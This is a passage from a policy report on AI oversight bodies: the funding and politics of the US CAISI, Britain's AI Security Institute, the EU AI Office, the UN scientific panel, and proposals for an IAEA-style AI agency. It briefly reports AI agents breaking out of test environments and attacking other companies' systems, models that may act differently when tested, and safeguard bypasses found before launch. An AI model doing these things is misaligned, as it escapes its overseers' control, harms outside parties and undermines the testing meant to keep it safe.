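In a typical cyber test, evaluators put a model in a closed computer network with known flaws and measure how far it can break in without help. For chemical and biological risks, they usually ask the model questions whose answers would help someone make a weapon, and specialists judge whether it offers more than a textbook or search engine would. Evaluators may need a version of the model without the developer's usual restrictions, because those would hide what it can do.

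AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction, are harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that no standard process yet exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. An evaluator who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Checking every step takes more time, so a small staff can test fewer systems.

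These tests overlap little with the work of the treaty bodies, and neither can replace the other. OPCW inspectors visit plants that could make chemical weapons, while AI evaluators test whether a model could give an untrained person some of the knowledge that chemists at those plants have.

The centre also helps NIST write guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans that followed a workshop with more than 400 participants. The plans include voluntary principles for when an agent goes beyond its task during training or testing.

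No company has to submit a model to the centre or act on its findings. A bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 9363, would give the centre a basis in law but keep cooperation voluntary, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the centre license private auditors. Developers of the most advanced models would need a licensed auditor but could ignore its advice. Transformer reported that a dispute over overriding state AI laws had left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

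### Ten million dollars a year

The statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 appropriations law directs "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and "up to $10,000,000" of that to the centre, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Both chambers of Congress passed the law by large majorities in January 2026. The centre received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

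The centre's funding was $10 million in 2026, the same as in 2024. If prices rose by 3% a year, that bought what $9.4 million had bought in 2024. The centre is one of the newest monitoring bodies, and its funding was frozen in cash terms before IAEA members imposed the same freeze on their inspectors.

| | $ million a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | 10 | Appropriated |
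| NIST's base figure for 2026 | 11 | Starting point for the 2027 request |
| 2026 funding with half of a two-year loan | about 15 | Available to spend |
| President's request for 2027 | 28 | Awaiting Congress |
| H.R. 9363, 2027 to 2032 | 20 | Authorisation, approved in committee |
| Estimate by the bill's sponsor | about 100 | Amendment withdrawn |

The loan is $10 million over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for computer projects across the government. The fund's managers have preferred full repayment since May 2025, though they may accept less for urgent cybersecurity work, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. Repaying the full loan would eventually cost the centre a full year's appropriation. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, proposed and then withdrew an amendment to H.R.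 9363 on loan reimbursement, according to the committee.

The request for 2027 would raise the centre's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives the new total as $27 million. The discrepancy probably comes from $0.947 million in adjustments to existing costs, which NIST counts towards the centre's increase and the committee leaves out:

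$16.053 million + $0.947 million = $17.0 million

The increase would support 34 new posts, at about $470,000 each. That is well above a federal salary, so much of the money is presumably for computing power and other costs of testing. About $11 million would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems. Another $5 million would go to research, "publishing of evaluations of frontier models" and promoting AI that protects free speech and American values. The administration requested this money in April 2026, and in June it told the centre to stop publishing its assessments.

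NIST would have to fund the increase from a smaller budget. The request would cut its laboratory programmes by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Quantum technology would lose $28 million, and biotechnology and biomanufacturing would lose $19 million, a third of their funding. Because one agency is proposing both the cuts and the AI increase in the same account, this is the closest the centre comes to benefiting from a transfer. But the cuts are much larger than the increase, and the biotechnology money pays for measurement and industrial standards, which have no direct link to monitoring biological weapons.

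### The bill's $20 million and its sponsor's $100 million

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote H.R. 9363, which would authorise $20 million a year, less than the president requested. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that it was not yet possible to know exactly how much the centre needed. According to Transformer, he also withdrew it because House rules barred the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was then $20 million. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, supported a higher figure but did not want the issue to endanger the bill.

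In July Obernolte said that the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year". This was his judgement of what its growing list of duties would require. His committee had just also asked it to track how far AI systems can carry out AI research on their own.

Hiring may limit how quickly the centre can use more money. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, agreed in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", but said that the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty". The bill also caps how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to lift that cap because he did not yet know the right number.

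### Separate bills for AI testing and nuclear security

The centre's money has to come from the yearly appropriations bills, whatever H.R. 9363 authorises. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees divide their total spending among twelve subcommittees, each of which writes one bill. The commerce, justice and science subcommittee decides NIST's funding, and the energy and water subcommittee decides funding for nuclear non-proliferation. The Senate Appropriations Committee published its versions of these two bills separately.

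Each subcommittee divides a fixed total. CAISI therefore competes for money with space exploration, the 2030 census and federal law enforcement, while nuclear security competes with warheads, energy research and dams. If the energy subcommittee cuts nuclear security by $20 million, it can spend the money on dams but cannot give it to CAISI. The full committee could shift money between the two subcommittees, but when it sets their totals it divides tens of billions of dollars and does not vote on how to split money between AI testing and nuclear security.

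The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* puts the 2026 total for the bill that funds CAISI at $82.6 billion. CAISI received about one dollar in every 8,000 of that. The loan came from a fund that Congress finances through a third bill, which covers financial services and general government.

Advocates follow the same divisions. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations asked the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee and its commerce subcommittee for more money for NIST and CAISI (ARI, 2026). They had no reason to approach the energy subcommittee, or to argue that AI deserved money more than nuclear security did.

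The White House budget office sees both requests, because it reviews every agency's plans before they go to Congress. For 2027 it approved more money for CAISI and less for securing nuclear material abroad. Its officials may have compared the two, but the increase for CAISI is about an eighth of the cut to that nuclear programme, and NIST links the increase to the president's AI plan rather than to savings elsewhere.

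### The 2027 appropriation

The House Appropriations Committee approved its commerce and science bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The House bill would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than the president requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee supports AI research at NIST and recommends $81.1 billion for its whole bill (*Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*).

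Neither chamber had passed the bill by late November, so the centre is operating under the same stopgap as the nuclear programmes. Another stopgap will probably follow. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Appropriations Committee, said he heard colleagues discussing only an extension to February or March (quoted in Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). The White House has sent Congress a list of exceptions for a stopgap lasting until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Akin's examples include submarines, missile defence and NASA's Moon programme, but not AI testing.

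Even if Congress granted the full $28 million on 31 March, the centre would have only six months of the fiscal year left to start hiring and testing on that scale. Stopgap funding favours existing spending, so the stopgap that has protected the nuclear programmes has also kept CAISI from growing.

H.R. 9363 will lapse if it has not become law by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins. Its supporters would then have to introduce it again.

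### The White House and the centre in 2026

Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, became the centre's director in April 2026. The White House forced him out after four days. Transformer and Hindustan Times link his removal partly to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

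In May the centre announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. White House officials told it to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI.

President Trump signed the order in June. It called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order was a victory for Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who wanted security to count for more in testing. Some other officials were annoyed because they thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memo the White House published the same week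 mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out the centre.

That month, Cairncross and other officials stopped the centre from publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. In August, members of Congress began asking about the halt, and the centre had still not resumed publication in November.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, which returned on 1 July. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The centre appears to have tested one of the models days earlier, and Fall received a briefing on its technical abilities, but the findings seem to have had little effect. The centre also had only a minor part in the decisions to delay and then approve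 OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

These decisions showed that the Commerce Department can block a model through its export rules, but that the law gives its model-testing specialists no say in when it does so.

Transformer favours a stronger centre, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also supports AI safety work. But a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times also describes security officials taking control. Transformer also notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on these models list flaws found by the British AI Security Institute but none found by CAISI. This is weaker evidence, because CAISI may have reported flaws privately.

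### Independence and influence

The centre's new informal reporting to the White House has renewed an argument about how close it should be to the president. Critics fear that this arrangement will soften the centre's findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hopes nonpartisan or bipartisan experts will make such policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objects to treating model safety mainly as a national security matter, because he thinks this favours secrecy and overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

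An informal arrangement adds to the problem because an official could ask for a change without leaving a record. Nobody has shown that the White House altered a finding, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice if it did while the assessments stay unpublished. The removal of Burns makes the concern more plausible, since the centre tests both Anthropic's models and its competitors' and needs to treat them equally.

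The case for closer ties is that independence helped the centre little in June, when people with access to the president made the decisions. If a White House office relied on the centre's results, it would give the centre a way to reach those people and perhaps an ally in budget negotiations.

So far, more evidence supports the critics' view. By November the centre had lost its public voice and its permanent leadership, and its yearly appropriation was still $10 million. In October President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists its leaders as the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, none of whom runs the centre or NIST.

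The reporting arrangement is recent and could still bring the centre money or influence. Letting the centre publish again, with dangerous technical details removed, would answer much of the criticism and need not weaken its ties to the White House.

OpenAI has also asked for a stronger centre. Its support carries some weight because it has firsthand experience of the testing, but the company also has its own reasons for wanting one. AI companies worry that security officials may slow their releases, and they may prefer a civilian office that cannot give them orders.

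### More attention, the same capacity

Political attention to AI rose sharply in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. At a hearing the next day, Obernolte cited the attack as a reason to strengthen CAISI. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). More than two dozen House members from both parties have since joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation.

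The loan helped the civilian centre, but it still has far less money than its British counterpart and has to test more capable systems than it did in 2024. A voluntary agreement between the White House and the leading companies relies on "independent auditors", and the administration has not said how it will check that companies keep their promises. Companies can limit what private auditors see, or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role is left for government testing if companies also build their own evaluation teams and hire outside ones.

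Intelligence and defence agencies could be testing models with money that does not appear in public budgets, so the government as a whole may be doing more testing even though CAISI's budget is flat. But those agencies are unlikely to share their results with the public and independent researchers, which CAISI did until June.

Few people have openly opposed giving the centre more money. The president requested the increase, and his science adviser and members of both parties support it. Some of the president's AI advisers have warned that overzealous testing could slow the industry, but they object more to the centre's role than to its budget. The centre is still waiting for the money mainly because Congress has not finished its 2027 spending bills.

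## AI oversight bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United Nations

Britain, the European Union and the United Nations have also created bodies to monitor advanced AI. The budget of Britain's AI Security Institute is several times the size of CAISI's, but both can test unreleased models only if companies agree. The EU's AI Office has been able to fine developers since August 2026, though it has few staff to investigate them. The UN has a scientific panel with no power to inspect anything, and some governments now want an international agency modelled on the IAEA.

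### The British institute's budget

The British institute grew out of a taskforce for which the government promised £100 million in 2023, according to IBTimes UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce*. That November the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The new institute took over the taskforce's research and testing. The department kept the work of finding uses for AI in public services, according to Markson (2023), *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. The institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

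Its current budget plan dates from its time in the science department. The first row below gives the figures from DSIT (2025), and the second adjusts them for inflation, assuming prices rise by 2% a year.

| £ million | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned budget | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Value in 2025/26 prices | 66 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 56.5 | 55.4 |

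This was a 9% cash cut followed by a freeze, and it would have left the institute with 16% less to spend in real terms by 2029/30, although the department said it would "maintain current operations". The £240 million that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported for the institute in 2025 is the total for the four years at £60 million, not extra money.

The plan for a flat budget lasted about a year; one government can end a freeze much faster than the IAEA's 180 members can. In autumn 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and Professional Security's *Budget comments* confirms that the sum was in his Budget. The Treasury's announcement does not give a period for the money. If the government spread it evenly over the three years from 2027/28, the institute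 would have £100 million a year in total.

Even without the new money, the institute has £60 million ($78 million at $1.30 to the pound), nearly eight times the yearly appropriation of its American counterpart, CAISI. Mint's *AI oversight* calls the institute the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models.

The institute also costs Britain more than IAEA membership does. Britain's share of the UN scale is about 4%, and a similar share of the IAEA's regular budget comes to about €18 million a year, or roughly £15 million. The institute's planned budget is four times that. But Britain also runs its own non-proliferation programmes and makes voluntary contributions to the IAEA, so this comparison does not show that Britain spends more on AI testing than on nuclear monitoring.

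The institute's £120 million was part of a package of AI security measures that *Budget Bytes*, by the technology industry's trade association techUK, puts at more than £415 million. Most of the package is for cybersecurity and biosecurity rather than for monitoring AI. It includes £130 million for finding weaknesses in computer systems and defending them, £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is contributing. Credits cost a company less than their face value, and they would make the laboratory reliant on two companies whose products another public body tests.

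The Treasury's announcement does not name any programme that will lose money to pay for the package.

### Testing by permission

The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. It has given more than £15 million in research grants. Under voluntary agreements, AI developers let it test models before release. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every advanced model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

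Within weeks, the institute had lost some of that access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners on 1 September without first submitting it to the institute, although it had given American organisations access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them.

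On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name all of them. He conceded, in remarks quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The institute's access depended on the companies and, it seems, on Washington, so more money would not have prevented the interruption.

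The institute also cannot stop a model's release. In a House of Lords debate in June, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member said the institute had found ways around the safeguards on Mythos and Fable 5 before their launch. Some of these might have let users get instructions for making dangerous substances. Anthropic released the models anyway. It may have fixed some of the flaws first, but it was not obliged to. The member asked the government to give the institute legal power to delay or prevent such launches in Britain.

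Ministers have so far kept the arrangement voluntary. Asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Narayan has since said that Britain might legislate if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public. His plans of October 2026 include ways to report serious AI incidents, and the Budget set aside £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that act outside their instructions. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

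The case for keeping the institute out of regulation is reasonable. Companies may show more to researchers who cannot punish them, and the institute's findings can improve a model before anyone uses it. A power to block British launches would also have limited effect, since a dangerous model sold in America could still harm people in Britain. However, the voluntary arrangement depends on companies continuing to cooperate, and one company's failure to do so in September weakens this case.

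### The EU AI Office's powers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the versatile systems behind chatbots and agents. Developers have had to follow these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

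All developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks that include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The chemical and nuclear risks overlap with the concerns of the OPCW and the IAEA, though the AI Office deals with the companies that build models rather than with states, as those treaty bodies do.

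Enforcement starts with a request for information that states its legal basis, sets a deadline and warns of fines for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can then order the company to correct a problem, and the Commission can fine the company or restrict the model's access to the European market. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) adds that investigators may interview a company's staff and that the Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

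The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

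### A small staff for a large job

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, cites a Commission official who said that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams. The AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that about 35 people work on enforcement.

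The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. AP described the expansion as already under way, but according to Soares it still depends on the EU's 2027 budget. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report in Dagens PS, says that supervising the most capable models would probably take more than 150 people and that the EU's rigid pay scales are slowing recruitment. The 38 posts would bring the total to about 75 at most, half that estimate.

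The EU's general budget pays for the office, so its funding does not depend on dues from countries outside the EU. If each of the 145 current staff costs €100,000 to €200,000 a year, staffing costs between €15 million and €29 million a year, excluding computing and outside experts. This suggests that staffing is cheap compared with the British institute's whole budget.

With a few dozen people, the office can hardly investigate every kind of harm at once, so it has to choose its targets. Touzet wants it to concentrate on the handful of companies with the most capable models and to use its powers early. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Dagens PS against putting all the resources into cyberattacks and loss of control because those risks make headlines. Both concerns are legitimate, but harms such as discrimination also have other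 regulators, while few public bodies in Europe can examine whether an advanced model could help build a weapon.

American pressure could also make the Commission cautious. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google in July under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. A regulator that expects trade retaliation may settle for a quiet agreement with a company even when it can impose a fine.

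| | British AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | 145, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on compliance |
| Access to models | Developers agree to give it | The law lets the office demand it |
| Response to a dangerous model | Advise the developer and ministers | Order changes, fine the developer or restrict sales |

The British institute has more testing experience, while the AI Office has more ways to act on results. A tester without legal powers can lose access just when a model becomes more dangerous. An investigator who cannot test a model has to rely largely on the developer's own documents. The AI Act partly makes up for the office's small staff by letting the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models.

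The EU also has less power over a developer that does not sell in Europe. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) recounts that when the US government eased its June export controls on Anthropic, it authorised the release of the company's most capable model to roughly a hundred American institutions. Losing the European market is not much of a threat to a company whose own government is keeping the model in the United States.

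### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence gives governments a shared assessment of AI's capabilities and risks. Its 40 members come from 37 countries and serve three-year terms independently of any government or company. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. It is modelled on the UN's climate panel, according to Origo's *ENSZ főtitkár* (2026), a Hungarian report on the panel's launch.

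The UN's scientific panel on AI met for the first time in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on jobs, security and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A fuller report is due in 2027.

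The panel found that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt, and that there were few methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. Most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The best argument for the panel is that the American and British governments can have models tested, while most others have to rely on what companies and those two governments tell them.

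Ressa said that the panel included only findings with broad scientific agreement, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That should make its reports harder to dismiss, but it also delays warnings about new dangers. The panel itself observed that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of politics, but scientists need to be free of political influence to produce credible ones.

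The panel advises but does not regulate (Moon, 2026, *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*). It cannot demand a model from a company or visit a data centre. It should therefore cost far less than an inspectorate, but it still needs UN staff to organise its meetings and help prepare its reports while the UN is cutting posts.

### The UN's budget cut and unpaid American dues

The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, says the budget largely reflects a 15% cut proposed by Secretary-General António Guterres. By IISD's own figures, however, the total is $270 million below the 2025 budget, a fall of about 7%. The budget also abolishes 2,900 posts, a much steeper cut.

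Late payments have worsened the UN's finances. On 1 December 2025, members owed $877 million for that year and $709 million for earlier years, a total of $1,586 million. The United States paid nothing in 2025 and made a single payment of $160 million in February 2026, after Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse".

By August the United States owed the UN about $5 billion (Amiri and Lee, 2026, *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*), including $3 billion for peacekeeping and more than $2 billion for the regular budget. The State Department had just told Congress that it planned to pay $850 million, of which $725 million was for the regular budget. The $725 million is slightly less than the American share of the 2026 regular budget, which is 22%, so most of the debt from earlier years would remain. Some Republicans in Congress objected to the payment because they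 wanted more concessions from the UN first.

The Trump administration's demands concern the size of the UN's staff, its aid to Palestinian refugees and what the administration regards as the UN's ideological positions. Its opposition to UN work on AI is a separate policy. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the administration continued to "push back against global AI governance" at the UN and elsewhere, according to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*. In February, after the UN launched its panel, he said that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI and that bureaucracy and centralised control would not lead to a brighter future.

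His objection applies more to an agency with inspectors than to a panel that writes reports. But the US government may see the panel as a first step towards regulation, and the panel's supporters do hope that governments will act on its findings. The UN took on new work on AI while shrinking overall, which shows that its priorities changed but not that it paid for the panel with money from disarmament. IISD's account of the budget negotiations does not link the cuts to the panel.

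### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

The idea of an international AI agency predates the panel. In 2023 OpenAI suggested that a body like the IAEA could restrict the deployment of AI systems, check compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power. Guterres said he would favour such an agency, though only member states could create it, according to TRT World's *UN backs idea of creating global AI watchdog to tackle misinformation*.

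The proposal returned in 2026, after AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked other companies' systems. In September the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, called on UN members to work towards an international institution for AI. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), it would set standards, help to verify compliance and bring countries together when AI systems reached certain levels of ability. Støre compared it to the IAEA. The same month Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW for eight years, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world had governed other global risks and had to do so again.

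Accascina's version is more specific about what inspectors would do. He argues that the UN has concentrated on how people use AI and has no presence where companies build it. Technical staff at the agency he proposes could examine a laboratory's work and evaluate training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. The agency would also run a shared system for reporting incidents. He asks why two countries should have the assurance of testing while 191 do not.

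No international AI inspectorate exists, but the budgets of older bodies give an idea of what one might cost. The British institute plans to spend about €70 million a year, mostly on testing and research. An international agency with the OPCW's budget, about €83 million, could probably afford a similar number of testers and some inspectors. Under the UN scale, the United States would owe about €18 million of that budget and China about €17 million.

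Those two countries would also be the main places to inspect. The UN panel found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The agency would therefore get over 40% of its income from the two governments with the most to lose from its findings, and both have recently paid the IAEA late. The new agency might also compete with the IAEA and the OPCW for dues, since the same large contributors would pay for all three and are already holding down the budgets of the existing two.

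Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, has spoken out against global control of AI, according to RIA Novosti. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control.

### Counting uranium and counting AI

Kozyulin's objection points to the biggest difference between the two technologies. Safeguards work largely because nuclear material is physical and a plant cannot lose any without having less left. Inspectors check a plant's records with a simple sum:

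missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 20 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find only 85 kg, the plant has to account for the other 5 kg. Small differences can come from measurement errors, so inspectors also calculate how large a difference they should expect.

The IAEA also has a fixed measure of the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Iran's 440 kg of uranium, enriched to as much as 60%, contains up to 264 kg of uranium-235, so the agency estimates that it could be enough for about ten weapons.

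An AI model is a file of numbers that a thief can copy without removing the original, so comparing opening and closing stocks would not reveal the theft. There is also no equivalent of the 25 kg threshold. Evaluators have to judge what a model could help someone do, and that changes when users find new ways to prompt it or connect it to other software. Bengio has pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, which means a model may perform differently in a test than in normal use, a problem inspectors do not face when weighing uranium.

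Computer chips are the closest thing in AI to nuclear material. The most advanced ones are expensive, few companies can make them, and training a leading model takes many thousands of them in data centres that use a lot of electricity. An agency could register the chips, count them and check where they are, so OpenAI's suggestion of tracking computing power would be the most practical part of the plan.

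Inspectors who counted chips would also need to know what the chips had been used for, because the same chips can train a medical model or one that finds flaws in computer systems. Companies would resist disclosing this for fear of losing trade secrets. As training methods improve, developers need fewer chips to reach a given level of ability, so a limit based on computing power would have to fall over time, whereas 25 kg of uranium-235 is as dangerous now as it was in 1957. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Narayan has suggested that Britain could use its experience in chip design to develop ways of verifying compliance with AI rules, but he described this field as still in its infancy.

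OPCW inspectors already visit privately owned chemical plants, so private ownership is a lesser obstacle than getting countries to agree to inspections. Non-nuclear states accepted IAEA inspections in return for promised help with peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. An AI agreement would need a comparable exchange, perhaps one that gives countries access to advanced models they cannot build themselves. The IAEA opened in 1957, but the treaty that required most countries to put all their nuclear material under safeguards did not take effect until 1970.

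Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, proposed a more modest body in a Foreign Affairs essay of December 2026. It would be an international organisation dedicated to setting AI standards, modelled on the boards that govern global finance. Trager sees little hope of a binding treaty between China and the United States for now, because each believes it has to outpace the other. The organisation would need far fewer staff than an inspectorate, and national regulators could write its standards into their own rules. But national bodies would have to check compliance, and most countries do not yet have one that can do so.

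## Private foundations' funding of nuclear, AI and biosecurity work

Private foundations' nuclear grants mostly support think tanks, university centres and unofficial talks between experts from rival countries. Common estimates put these grants at $30 million to $50 million a year, at most about 2% of what Congress gives the US non-proliferation account. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the two largest funders, stopped its nuclear grants after 2020 except for a three-year closing programme. A new fund planned to make up much of the loss but lost its funding when a cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. Most of the foundations that left nuclear work, however, did not switch to AI or biology.

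### MacArthur's "big bet"

MacArthur began funding international security work in 1984. Its early grantees contributed to the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure Soviet nuclear weapons and material after the Cold War, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. Small grants like these can fund ideas that influence much larger government budgets.

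In 2015 the MacArthur Foundation began to concentrate its giving on a few "big bets", which were large, time-limited programmes. The nuclear one aimed to end the production of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium and eliminate existing stocks. By June 2020 MacArthur had made 228 grants under it, worth $100.8 million, to 88 organisations. These figures come from *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* by Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020), who worked for ORS Impact, a consultancy that MacArthur had hired to evaluate the programme.

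MacArthur estimated that it provided about 45% of philanthropic funding for civil society groups working on nuclear issues. Figures in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) imply a share of about 32%, or $15 million of $47 million a year. Alexandra Toma used data from the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of foundations that she ran. The estimates probably differ because they cover different years or different sets of grantees. Some organisations depended heavily on MacArthur. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, got $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget from the foundation, according to its statement *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*.

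Under MacArthur's plan, grantees would develop policy proposals and keep officials and experts from different countries talking. By 2025, this work would help to stabilise the treaties, agreements and habits that restrain nuclear weapons. Governments could then negotiate, by 2030, an agreement to end production of weapons-usable material and eliminate the stocks.

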